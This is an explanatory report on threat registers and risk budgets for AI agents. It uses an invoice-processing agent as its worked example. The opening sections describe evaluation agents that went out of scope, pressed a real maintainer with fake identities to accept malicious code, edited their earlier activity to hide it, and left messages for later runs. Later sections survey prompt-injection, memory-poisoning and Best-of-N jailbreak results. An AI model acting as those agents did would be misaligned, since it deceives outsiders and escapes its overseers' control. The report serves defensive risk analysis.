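Most of the activity came from one long run in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer for approval, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test.

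AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team caught the transfers through general network monitoring because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they did not break out of a sandbox to get online. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full capabilities. Nobody had told the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the challenge only by going out of scope. But this can't be the whole explanation, because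 agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI saw only a few events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also could not establish when the agents recognised that they were acting on the real world, or how far they treated the outsiders as part of the exercise.

Some observers attribute the attacks on real targets mostly to the set-up. Willison (2026) found them "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no filters. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out in the same article that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers despite strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

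The set-up clearly contributed, but it doesn't explain why models behave so differently in similar conditions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent and Opus 5.5 in none.

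The low figures may be too reassuring. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, and they might act differently without that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because its reasoning in 89 percent of samples included a statement that the tool results were fabricated.

The same researchers tested how much a written prohibition helps. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 used to continue the original task, adding 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction made attacks much less likely but did not prevent them all. A prohibition in the main prompt, where such rules usually go, might work better.

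Another Anthropic investigation suggests a far lower rate under different conditions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Anthropic believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 47,000. A fourth case was in transcripts the search had missed.

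The figures of one in 47,000 and nine in 43 could both be right, because Anthropic counted only break-ins, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action. AISI's agents also all had internet access, and many of those in Anthropic's transcripts may not have.

None of these rates apply to the invoice agent, because its job is not hacking. But its threat register still needs rows for benign triggers, such as a task the agent can't finish in the intended way.

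### Attackers who change the input or try again

An attacker can look for a version of the input that makes a harmful action more likely. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which adapts STRIDE to generative AI, reports success rates for five kinds of attack on one test system built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The rates ranged from 70 to 90 percent before the testers added defences and from 10 to 20 percent afterwards. In one demonstration, a malicious email made the model grant administrator rights, and the same attack failed once tags marked the email's text as data. But attacks hidden in outside content still worked 10 percent of the time after mitigation, so one failed attack does not justify listing the threat's probability as zero.

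An attack's success depends only partly on the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that many attacks on two agents still succeeded when repeated with several different models. It concludes that the attacks exploit how the agents are built. Switching models in response to a bad row may therefore hardly change the probability.

The harmful text can arrive before the run that goes wrong. With memory poisoning, an attacker gradually alters what an agent stores between tasks. If the invoice agent kept notes on each supplier, a fraudster could send an email in March saying that the supplier would soon change banks, then send the forged invoice in June. The trigger entry for that row would have to include both the notes and the invoice.

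An attacker can also try again. The fraudster controls how many emails to send, and even a small chance of success per run can make success likely over enough attempts. Learning what happened helps the fraudster, for example if the company replies with a query about the account number.

The company's own software can add attempts too. If it restarts a run whenever the payment service is slow to respond, the agent may approve a forged invoice on the second run that it would have flagged on the first. Agents also retry within a single run. AISI found that its agent kept looking for ways to reach a difficult goal. The analyst should therefore count attempts as well as runs.

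### Failures that copies of a model share

The company may run several copies of the agent, but they share the same parameters, so an invoice layout that confuses one will probably confuse the others. Suppose the agent misreads an unusual layout with probability 1 in 100, and 100 invoices arrive in that layout. If the failures are independent, the company should expect about one mistake. If they are completely linked, it will usually see none but occasionally 100. The expected number is the same, but a company that could absorb one wrong payment might not be able to absorb 100.

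Some of the AISI failures seem to result from shared tendencies. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently arrived at the same out-of-scope method, which the GPT-5.6 Sol run also used. A company therefore can't assume that models from two developers will fail independently.

Other failures spread from one run to the next. One agent in the AISI test left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. The nine affected Mythos 5 runs are therefore not independent observations, so the true rate is less certain than a count of nine in 43 would suggest.

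Cleaning up between runs may not break such a link. Scientific American reports that OpenAI agents involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face had used an internal software store as a message board for weeks. OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, but the agents re-created it another way.

An analyst can look for this kind of link by listing everything that one run can write and a later run can read. For the invoice agent, the list has one item, the changes to bank details that the finance manager approves.

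### Permitted steps that are harmful together

The invoice agent in OpenAI's guide notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the rules, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, while conventional software would stop because it had no rule for renewals.

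The Frontier Model Forum describes a combination that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, collect private information and send it out. The invoice agent has the first two. If the company later lets it answer suppliers' questions by email, it will have the third as well. The company should then review the whole register rather than only add a row for the new permission.

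A harmful combination of actions can also span several runs. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name with a new account number, and the payment service refuses it because the account is not in the register. To get the invoice paid, the agent proposes the new account as a change of bank details. The finance manager approves the proposal because it looks routine and comes from the company's own system, and the next run pays the invoice. A rule against proposing new details and paying the same supplier in one run would not stop this, because the payment comes in a later run.

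For such cases, the register needs a row for the final harm and a record of the steps that lead to it. One way to record the steps is an attack-defence tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the necessary steps and possible defences branching out below. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses STRIDE to find threats to a healthcare assistant, then builds such trees to quantify the risk. However, multiplying the average error rates of the steps may underestimate the risk, because a forgery good enough to fool the agent is more likely than most to fool the finance manager too.

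### Four rows for the invoice agent

The figures below are assumptions that the company would replace with measurements.

| Harmful action | Trigger | Probability per run | Runs a year | Who controls retries | Linked failures | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a genuine invoice twice | A reminder with a copy of a paid invoice | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | The supplier, with no bad intent | Slightly, through similar reminders | Usually, by a refund |
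| Submits payment for a forged invoice | A forged email | 1 in 100, for the most effective forgery known | 200 | The fraudster | Yes, the fraudster can reuse wording that works | Rarely |
| Proposes a fraudster's bank details | A forged request, or a refused payment | 1 in 2 | 40 | The fraudster, and the agent after a refusal | Yes, an approved change affects every later payment to that supplier | The change, yes; payments already sent, rarely |
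| Pays the wrong amount after misreading a decimal comma | A faulty model update | 1 in 2 while the fault lasts, otherwise near zero | 2,500 | Nobody | Yes, all invoices in that format | Usually, by a refund |

The first row involves no attacker. The agent can't read the payment log, so it has to recognise reminders by their wording, and the company should expect about five double payments a year. The third row has a high probability because the agent is supposed to pass on requests that look genuine. About 20 forged requests a year would reach the finance manager.

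The last row shows how an average can mislead. Some countries write 1,250.00 as 1.250,00, and about ten invoices a day use that format. Suppose a faulty update arrives once every two years and goes unnoticed for ten working days, during which the agent gets about 50 payments wrong. The average is 25 a year, or 1 percent of the invoices in that format, but typically one year would have about 50 wrong payments and the other none.

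The second row has the lowest expected count, at two payments a year. It still deserves attention before the double payments, because the company will rarely get the money back. Its count is also the least dependable in the table, because it depends on how many forgeries fraudsters send. If they sent 2,000 instead of 200, the company would expect 20 payments, even with no change in the agent.

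## Estimating what an attacker gains from repeated attempts

The company receives 200 forged invoices a year, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being paid, so it expects to pay two. It also needs to know how likely it is to pay none in a year, and how quickly that chance shrinks if the fraudster keeps trying.

### The formula for independent attempts

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next, the chance that all $k$ of them fail is $1-p$ multiplied by itself $k$ times. In every other case at least one succeeds:

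$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For 200 forgeries at 1 in 100, this gives a chance of $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87 percent, that at least one succeeds during the year. While $k$ is much smaller than $1/p$, the chance is close to $kp$, so ten forgeries give just under 10 percent. A hundred give 63 percent rather than 100, because some of the successes fall in years that already had one.

The formula holds only if $p$ is the same on every attempt, and linked failures break this condition. If one forged layout in 100 always fools the agent and the others never do, a fraudster who picks a layout at random and sends it 200 times has a 1 percent chance of any success, rather than the 87 percent the formula gives.

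### When some scenarios are weaker than others

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Testers usually work with a set of attack scenarios, each with its own task, its own place for the attacker's text and its own harmful action. The attack success rate at $k$ is the share of scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If scenario $i$ has success probability $p_i$ and there are $n$ scenarios, its expected value is

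$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Averaging the $p_i$ first and putting the result into the simple formula gives a different answer. If an attack works half the time in 10 percent of scenarios and once in 1,000 attempts in the other 90 percent, the average success rate is 5.1 percent.

| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios with at least one success | Simple formula with p = 5.1% |
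|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 11% | 41% |
| 100 | 19% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 100% |

Ten attempts are enough to break nearly all the weak scenarios, and the scenarios that remain hardly ever break. The simple formula treats every scenario as moderately weak, so it predicts that nearly all of them will be broken by the hundredth attempt. The formula never underestimates the share of broken scenarios, because the curve $(1-p)^k$, which gives the chance that a scenario is still unbroken after $k$ attempts, bends upwards as a function of $p$. Its average over the scenarios is therefore at least as high as its value at the average $p$.

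That should not reassure a company too quickly, because the table covers only an attacker who is stuck with one scenario. An attacker who can pick a new scenario at random for each attempt has a 5.1 percent chance of success each time, and a 99.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. For the invoice agent, a scenario might be a forgery in the name of one particular supplier. A fraudster who has copies of only one supplier's invoices is limited to that scenario, but one with a list of all the company's suppliers can switch between them. If that fraudster also knows which suppliers' invoices the agent handles badly, the first attempt has an even chance of success.

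### The beta-binomial form

Scenarios rarely fall into two neat groups. A common way to describe their spread is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, many scenarios have success probabilities close to zero. If the $p_i$ follow a beta distribution, the number of successes $s$ in $k$ attempts on a random scenario follows the beta-binomial distribution:

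$$\Pr(s) = \binom{k}{s}\frac{B(s+\alpha,\;k-s+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Here $B$ is the beta function, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting $s=0$ gives the share of scenarios that survive all $k$ attempts, and it simplifies to a product:

$$1-\text{ASR@}k = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that the previous $j$ have failed. The chance that it succeeds is therefore $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+j)$, which shrinks with every failure because each one is further evidence that the scenario was hard from the start, though its difficulty doesn't change.

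With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1.9$, the average chance of success per attempt is 5 percent. After ten failures, the chance of success on the next attempt falls to 0.8 percent, and after a hundred it falls to 0.1 percent. The attack success rate is 5 percent at one attempt, 19 percent at ten, 35 percent at a hundred and 48 percent at a thousand. From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken scenarios by about 0.8, so that share follows a power law.

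### Where the power laws come from

Researchers saw this pattern in data before they could explain it. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues tested Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that sends a model many random variants of a request until it answers one. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. They found that the attack success rate approached 100 percent along a power law, with constants $a$ and $b$ that depended on the model and the kind of input:

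$$-\log(\text{ASR@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

This was odd, because the formula for independent attempts predicts that the chance of every attempt failing shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined each of the 159 requests in these data separately and found that the chance did shrink exponentially for each one. The power law appeared only when they averaged across requests.

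Their explanation concerns the requests with very small success probabilities. For small $p$, the chance of surviving $k$ attempts, $(1-p)^k$, is close to $e^{-kp}$. A request therefore probably survives if $p$ is well below $1/k$ and probably falls if $p$ is well above it. Suppose the density of requests near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, with a constant $C$. The share that survives is then

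$$\int_0^\infty C\,p^{b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Every request falls exponentially fast on its own schedule, but there is always a supply of harder ones whose turn has not yet come. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: an exact power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero. A beta distribution has it, with $b=\alpha$.

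The explanation also covers the exception of Llama 3 8B, a small open model on which the attack success rate rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded at least once within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

### What repeated tests have measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran an early test on agents. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and five harmful tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious script. Injections succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the rate rose to 80 percent, while the simple formula would have given almost 100 percent.

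Developers now publish such figures themselves. The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave attack success rates of 4.7 percent at one attempt, 33.6 percent at ten and 63 percent at a hundred. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses a newer benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI systems to find their weaknesses. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had already worked well across several models. Attackers' success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2 percent at one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15, compared with 3.1 and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between companies is not quite even, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards.

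The same card describes three tests with attackers who refine their attacks, and gives for each the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. The table compares all these measurements with the simple formula. The figures for Opus 5 are for the model with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards.

| Model and test | Attempts | Success per attempt | Simple formula | Measured |
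|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 25 | 57% | 100% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, web browsing | 10 | 3.7% | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% |
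| Opus 5, operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, and the last row shows why most clearly. That test made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7 or 8 percent. None of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios succeeded. The average of 0.54 percent matches neither group, and for a company whose own use resembles the weak scenario, it is too low by a factor of about 14.

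With so few scenarios, one more or one fewer broken scenario would change the result considerably. The success rate per attempt and the number of broken scenarios can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a layer that screens what the agent reads, the success rate per attempt in the coding test on Mythos 5 fell slightly, from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Chance may account for both changes, but a report that gave only one of these measures could mislead readers about the layer's effect.

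Newer models are harder to attack. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, was its most robust model so far on the newer Gray Swan benchmark. Its tests of that model also cover a handover that matters for repeated attempts, in which the product can pass a request blocked by a safety classifier to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the coding test, attackers broke Opus 4.8 in 7 percent of attempts, against 0.56 percent for Opus 5. The agent may therefore be much easier to attack in scenarios that trigger the handover, even though the customer chose a single model.

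### The 2026 competition

The largest set of attempts comes from a public competition that Gray Swan ran with AISI, CAISI and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants saw the models under random aliases, so they could not choose targets by reputation. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants successfully attacked every model at least once, but that success rates differed sharply between models and general ability alone did not explain the differences.

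The differences are just as large by scenario. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 (35 percent). They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. If they had spread these evenly, at 324 per scenario, the simple formula would have predicted success in 80 percent of scenarios.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The curves above flatten because they show the share of scenarios broken, which grows only when someone breaks a new one. The number of successes also grows when people break the same weak scenarios again. That makes it better for estimating a company's total losses, while the share is better for estimating how many of its tasks are open to attack.

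Attackers in the competition could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a fraudster usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the competition's attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. The competition did not cover attacks that take several exchanges with an agent.

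### Predicting many attempts from a few

A company worried about an attacker making 1,000 attempts on each scenario can't always run that many tests itself. It can instead make 100 attempts per scenario and put each scenario's success rate into the formula separately. This avoids the error of averaging the rates first, but it can underestimate the risk from scenarios where attacks rarely succeed. A scenario with a true success rate of 1 in 300 has a 72 percent chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. The formula would then predict no success however many attempts the attacker makes, although 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 96 percent.

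Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a beta distribution to the counts instead. A scenario with no successes then counts as evidence of a low rate, not as proof of a zero one. Their preferred method starts from the measured rate at $n$ attempts and uses the fitted $\alpha$ to extend it to a larger number $N$:

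$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the example with $\alpha=0.1$, a measured rate of 35 percent at 100 attempts predicts a rate of 48 percent at 1,000, which matches the exact calculation.

Tests of the method on jailbreaks used 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the shortcut. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 93 percent, and the method predicted 89 percent and the shortcut 77. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In three cases with a target of 95 percent, it predicted 466 attempts when the true number was 484, 382 when it was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

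Ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt can also lead a company to prepare for the wrong one. In the study, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar method. On artificial data with a known exponent $b$, its error in estimating $b$ was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line to the measured curve.

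In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponent is not fixed. Biroli attacked five open models of modest size, some with up to 10,000 variants of each request, and measured the exponent at different points along the curve. It rose from 0.1 at two variants to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of leveling off. Biroli proposes that the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution does, so attacks on the last remaining requests succeed after fewer attempts than a power law predicts. If this is right, a company that extrapolates a power law from a small test would underestimate how often an attacker succeeds with many attempts.

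Biroli used up to 100 variants to predict what share of requests would remain unbroken after up to 10,000, and the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 on the two models compared. On one of those models, however, both methods did equally well up to about 300 variants, and by the time they diverged, fewer than one request in 1,000 was still unbroken. The choice of method therefore matters most once an attacker has already succeeded on almost every request. For a fraudster who sends 200 invoices, the choice of test scenarios probably matters much more than the choice of method.

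Biroli also explains why some researchers had seen the power law change to an exponential after very many attempts. A test set contains a limited number of requests, and once only the hardest is left, the curve follows that request's exponential. A larger set would postpone the change. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe one set of requests under one kind of attack and may change if either does.

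Both studies concern harmful answers from chat models, not payments by agents. The same mathematics applies to agents, but the fitted numbers may differ.

### How the judge and the counting change the result

Every success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If a judge wrongly reports success on 1 percent of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent, it will report at least one success in 39.5 percent of scenarios after 50 attempts, even if no attack works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a judge with an acceptable error rate on single answers can be useless for repeated attempts.

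In one experiment, researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old open model, 100 times each with identical wording. None of the requests succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries, a judge that only looked for phrases of refusal counted all 50 as successes. A language model with detailed scoring instructions counted half of them, and an informal reading by a person gave about 42 percent. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal. The results suggest that repetition alone can get past a model that refuses at first, and that the measured size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

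Biroli found a similar gap. One automated judge flagged 4.4 percent of a set of answers as harmful and another flagged 0.3 percent. When a person checked samples of the flagged answers, 14 percent of those flagged by the first judge and 79 percent of those flagged by the second were harmful.

The invoice company can more easily tell whether an attack succeeded, because the payment service's records show whether the agent submitted a payment. In most scenarios, the competition also checked whether the agent took the harmful action, but it usually required the agent's final message to hide what had happened as well. About 16 percent of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the check for the harmful action, and roughly half of those also met the conditions for the final message, which produced the published figure of 8.5 percent. A fraudster who has been paid may not care whether the agent mentions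 it, so the 16 percent figure is closer to what the company needs.

The measured success rate also depends on how testers count and select attempts. The competition's 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of those that participants chose to submit for judging. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models, the rate rose from 0.5 to 2.5 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 8.5 to 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the selection excluded failed attacks.

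Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two methods. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, a method with up to 25 responses per request beat a method with a single response by 64 percent to 32 percent. When both had at most five, the first method lost by 16 percent to 66 percent. The change also gave the first method fewer separate starting points, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

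A success rate is usable in a threat register only if the entry also includes the number of attempts, how the testers chose them, and what they counted as success.

### Three ways to try again

The formula treats all attempts alike, but a fraudster can repeat an attack in three ways.

The simplest way to retry is to send the same input again and hope for a different result. The unchanged requests to Llama 2 show that this can work. The same variation means that even a proven attack may need several tries. In the competition, attacks that had already succeeded did not always succeed again on the same model, though at least half did on the Claude and GPT models.

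An attacker can also vary the input at random. Biroli measured the effect of this separately from resampling by drawing many variants of each request and many answers to each variant. Each variant had its own success probability. For the first few answers, repeating a variant helped an attacker about as much as trying a new one. After that, repetition helped less and less, because a variant that had failed several times was probably a poor one. A test that sends one forged invoice 100 times can therefore miss a weakness that 100 different forgeries would expose.

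Repeated attempts are most dangerous when the attacker learns from the results and improves the attack. The probability of success then rises from one attempt to the next, and a formula with a constant $p$ can greatly underestimate the risk. In the CAISI test, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. After specialists worked on the particular model, their best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. Even if repetitions of the old attack were fully independent, matching the success rate of a single try with the new one would take 14 or 15 attempts.

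Improved attacks can also work on other models and in other scenarios. The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 in the competition succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, and one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A success in one scenario can therefore raise the probability of success in many others at once, which neither the simple formula nor the beta-binomial accounts for.

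Suppose the fraudster learns enough from the first 100 forged invoices to raise the success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The company should then expect 11 wrongful payments from the year's 200 forgeries instead of two.

### What limits on retries can do

Anthropic notes that real attackers usually get fewer attempts than its tests allow, because repetition makes detection more likely. This is true only if someone counts the attempts and acts on the count. The company can do this in several ways, which work against different kinds of repetition.

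| Control | Same invoice again | Random variants | Learning from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | Stop it | Stop only variants that leave the stored fields unchanged | Little effect |
| Cap on automatic restarts | Removes the extra draws that the company's own software adds | Removes the same extra draws | Removes the same extra draws |
| Rate limit | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it and gives staff time to notice |
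| Lockout after a refusal | Ends it under that supplier's name | Ends it under that supplier's name | Ends it there, but not under other names |
| Replies that reveal nothing | No effect | No effect | Makes it harder |

A stored decision, or cached answer, is a verdict on an invoice that the system applies again if the same invoice comes back. The protection depends on how the system decides that two invoices are the same. If it compares the full text, adding one space gives the fraudster a new draw. It is better to compare the supplier, invoice number, amount and account. Suppose the year's 200 forgeries are really 20 invoices, each sent ten times with small changes of wording. Matching on those four fields reduces the agent's draws from 200 to 20, and the chance of at least one success from 87 percent to 18 percent. A fraudster who notices can change the invoice number each time and get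 all 200 draws again. The system should reuse only refusals, since reusing an approval would pay the same invoice twice.

Repetition is easiest to control when it comes from the company's own software. When that software restarts a run, it should keep any warning the agent has already raised. When the payment service refuses an account, the refusal should also block any proposal to register that account for the same supplier.

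Rate limits do little here because 200 forgeries over 250 working days come to less than one a day, hidden among 500 invoices. Any limit loose enough for honest suppliers will also let the fraudster through. Rate limits are more useful against automated attacks that send thousands of attempts in an hour, but even then they only delay a successful attempt unless someone uses the time to respond.

A lockout is stronger. After refusing a suspicious invoice, the company could hold all payments to that supplier until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. The fraudster then gets roughly one recognised attempt per supplier. With 400 suppliers, that still leaves 400 attempts, and each new name creates a fresh scenario, which is the case where the simple formula holds. A lockout also lets anyone delay an honest supplier's money by sending a clumsy forgery in its name.

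The company therefore also needs a limit across all suppliers. If it stops automatic payments after five refused forgeries in a month and sends every invoice to a person until the month ends, the fraudster gets about 60 attempts a year against the agent instead of 200. The chance of at least one success falls from 87 percent to 45 percent. The limit counts only forgeries that the agent or the payment service recognises, so if the agent discards some as junk mail without recording them, the fraudster gets more attempts than the limit intends.

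## Setting a risk budget

Even with a monthly limit on refused forgeries, the company has a 45 percent chance of paying at least one forged invoice in a year. Someone has to decide whether that is low enough. A risk budget records that decision as a ceiling on the probability or expected amount of a specified harm over a stated period. The company also has to divide the ceiling among the actions that could cause the harm and decide what happens once the budget runs out.

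### The harm, the period and the ceiling

The harm needs a definition that two people would apply the same way to the same logs. OpenAI advises companies to ask which outcomes are irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be hard to detect afterwards. For the invoice agent, the first harm to budget for is an unrecoverable wrong payment. The company might define this as money sent to someone it did not owe and not recovered within 60 days. This definition excludes double payments to honest suppliers because a refund usually settles them.

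A risk ceiling needs a time period, since a 5 percent chance per year becomes a 40 percent chance over ten years. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), which describes a design for tracking the combined risk of many agents, notes that short periods limit sudden bursts and long ones limit slow campaigns. A company may therefore want both a short-period ceiling and a long-period one. The invoice company starts with a one-year ceiling.

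No formula gives the ceiling. One reasonable starting point is how often clerks made the same mistake before the agent arrived. Suppose the directors accept at most a 5 percent chance of one or more unrecoverable wrong payments in a year. If each of the 125,000 runs has the same failure probability $p$ and the runs are independent, then

$$1-(1-p)^{125{,}000} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 1-0.95^{1/125{,}000} \approx 4.1\times 10^{-7}$$

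The target is about 4.1 wrong payments per ten million runs, or one in 2.4 million. At the company's volume, that is one wrong payment every 19 or 20 years. Testing may not be able to show a rate this low.

The assumed rate in the threat register is two forged invoices paid per year, or 16 per million runs, which is already 39 times the target. But the target applies to the whole system, so the agent doesn't have to meet it alone. Checking each account against a register of payees, for example, would provide much of the required reduction.

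### Dividing the ceiling among actions

Money can go astray in several ways, and each needs a share of the 5 percent. The union bound makes the division simple. For any events $A_1, \dots, A_n$,

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_n) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i)$$

The sum counts a year twice if two of the events happen in it, so it can be too high but never too low. If every route to the harm stays within its share, the total stays within 5 percent, even if the failures are linked in ways nobody has noticed. The same bound works across runs. Dividing 0.05 by 125,000 gives a limit of 4.0 in ten million per run, compared with 4.1 if the runs are assumed to be independent, so dropping that assumption makes the limit only slightly stricter.

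One possible division uses the register's assumed figures:

| Route to an unrecoverable wrong payment | Share | Occasions a year | Allowed probability each time | Agent alone | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a forged invoice | 3% | 200 forged invoices | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 100 | 67-fold |
| Paying a fraudster after a change of bank details | 1.5% | 40 forged requests | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 2 | 1,300-fold |
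| Anything the register missed | 0.5% | 125,000 runs | 1 in 25 million | Unknown | Unknown |

The second row covers the whole chain, from the forged request through the finance manager's approval to the payment. About 20 forged requests a year would reach the manager, who could approve at most one in 1,300 of them without exceeding the budget. Few people are that reliable, so the company can tell before measuring anything that this route needs another safeguard.

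If each of the three routes used its full share, the true chance would be 4.9 percent if they were independent and 3 percent if they always failed together. The bound is therefore close enough here, but it is useless when the probabilities add up to more than 1. This happens for the agent alone, where 200 forgeries at a 1 in 100 chance each add up to 2.

Each route has to meet its own limit, because one route can fail while the total stays acceptable. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) examines limits on the share of wrong fields in an agent's tool calls. A field is a single entry, such as an amount or an account number. In one test, GPT-4o-mini faced injection attacks under an overall limit of 10 percent. Only 2.9 percent of all fields violated the policy, but the fields the attackers targeted violated it every time. Separate limits for each kind of field kept those violations at zero. An invoice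 company with a single limit could likewise meet it despite a few fraudulent account numbers, because thousands of dates and amounts would be correct.

### When a limit on expected loss is better

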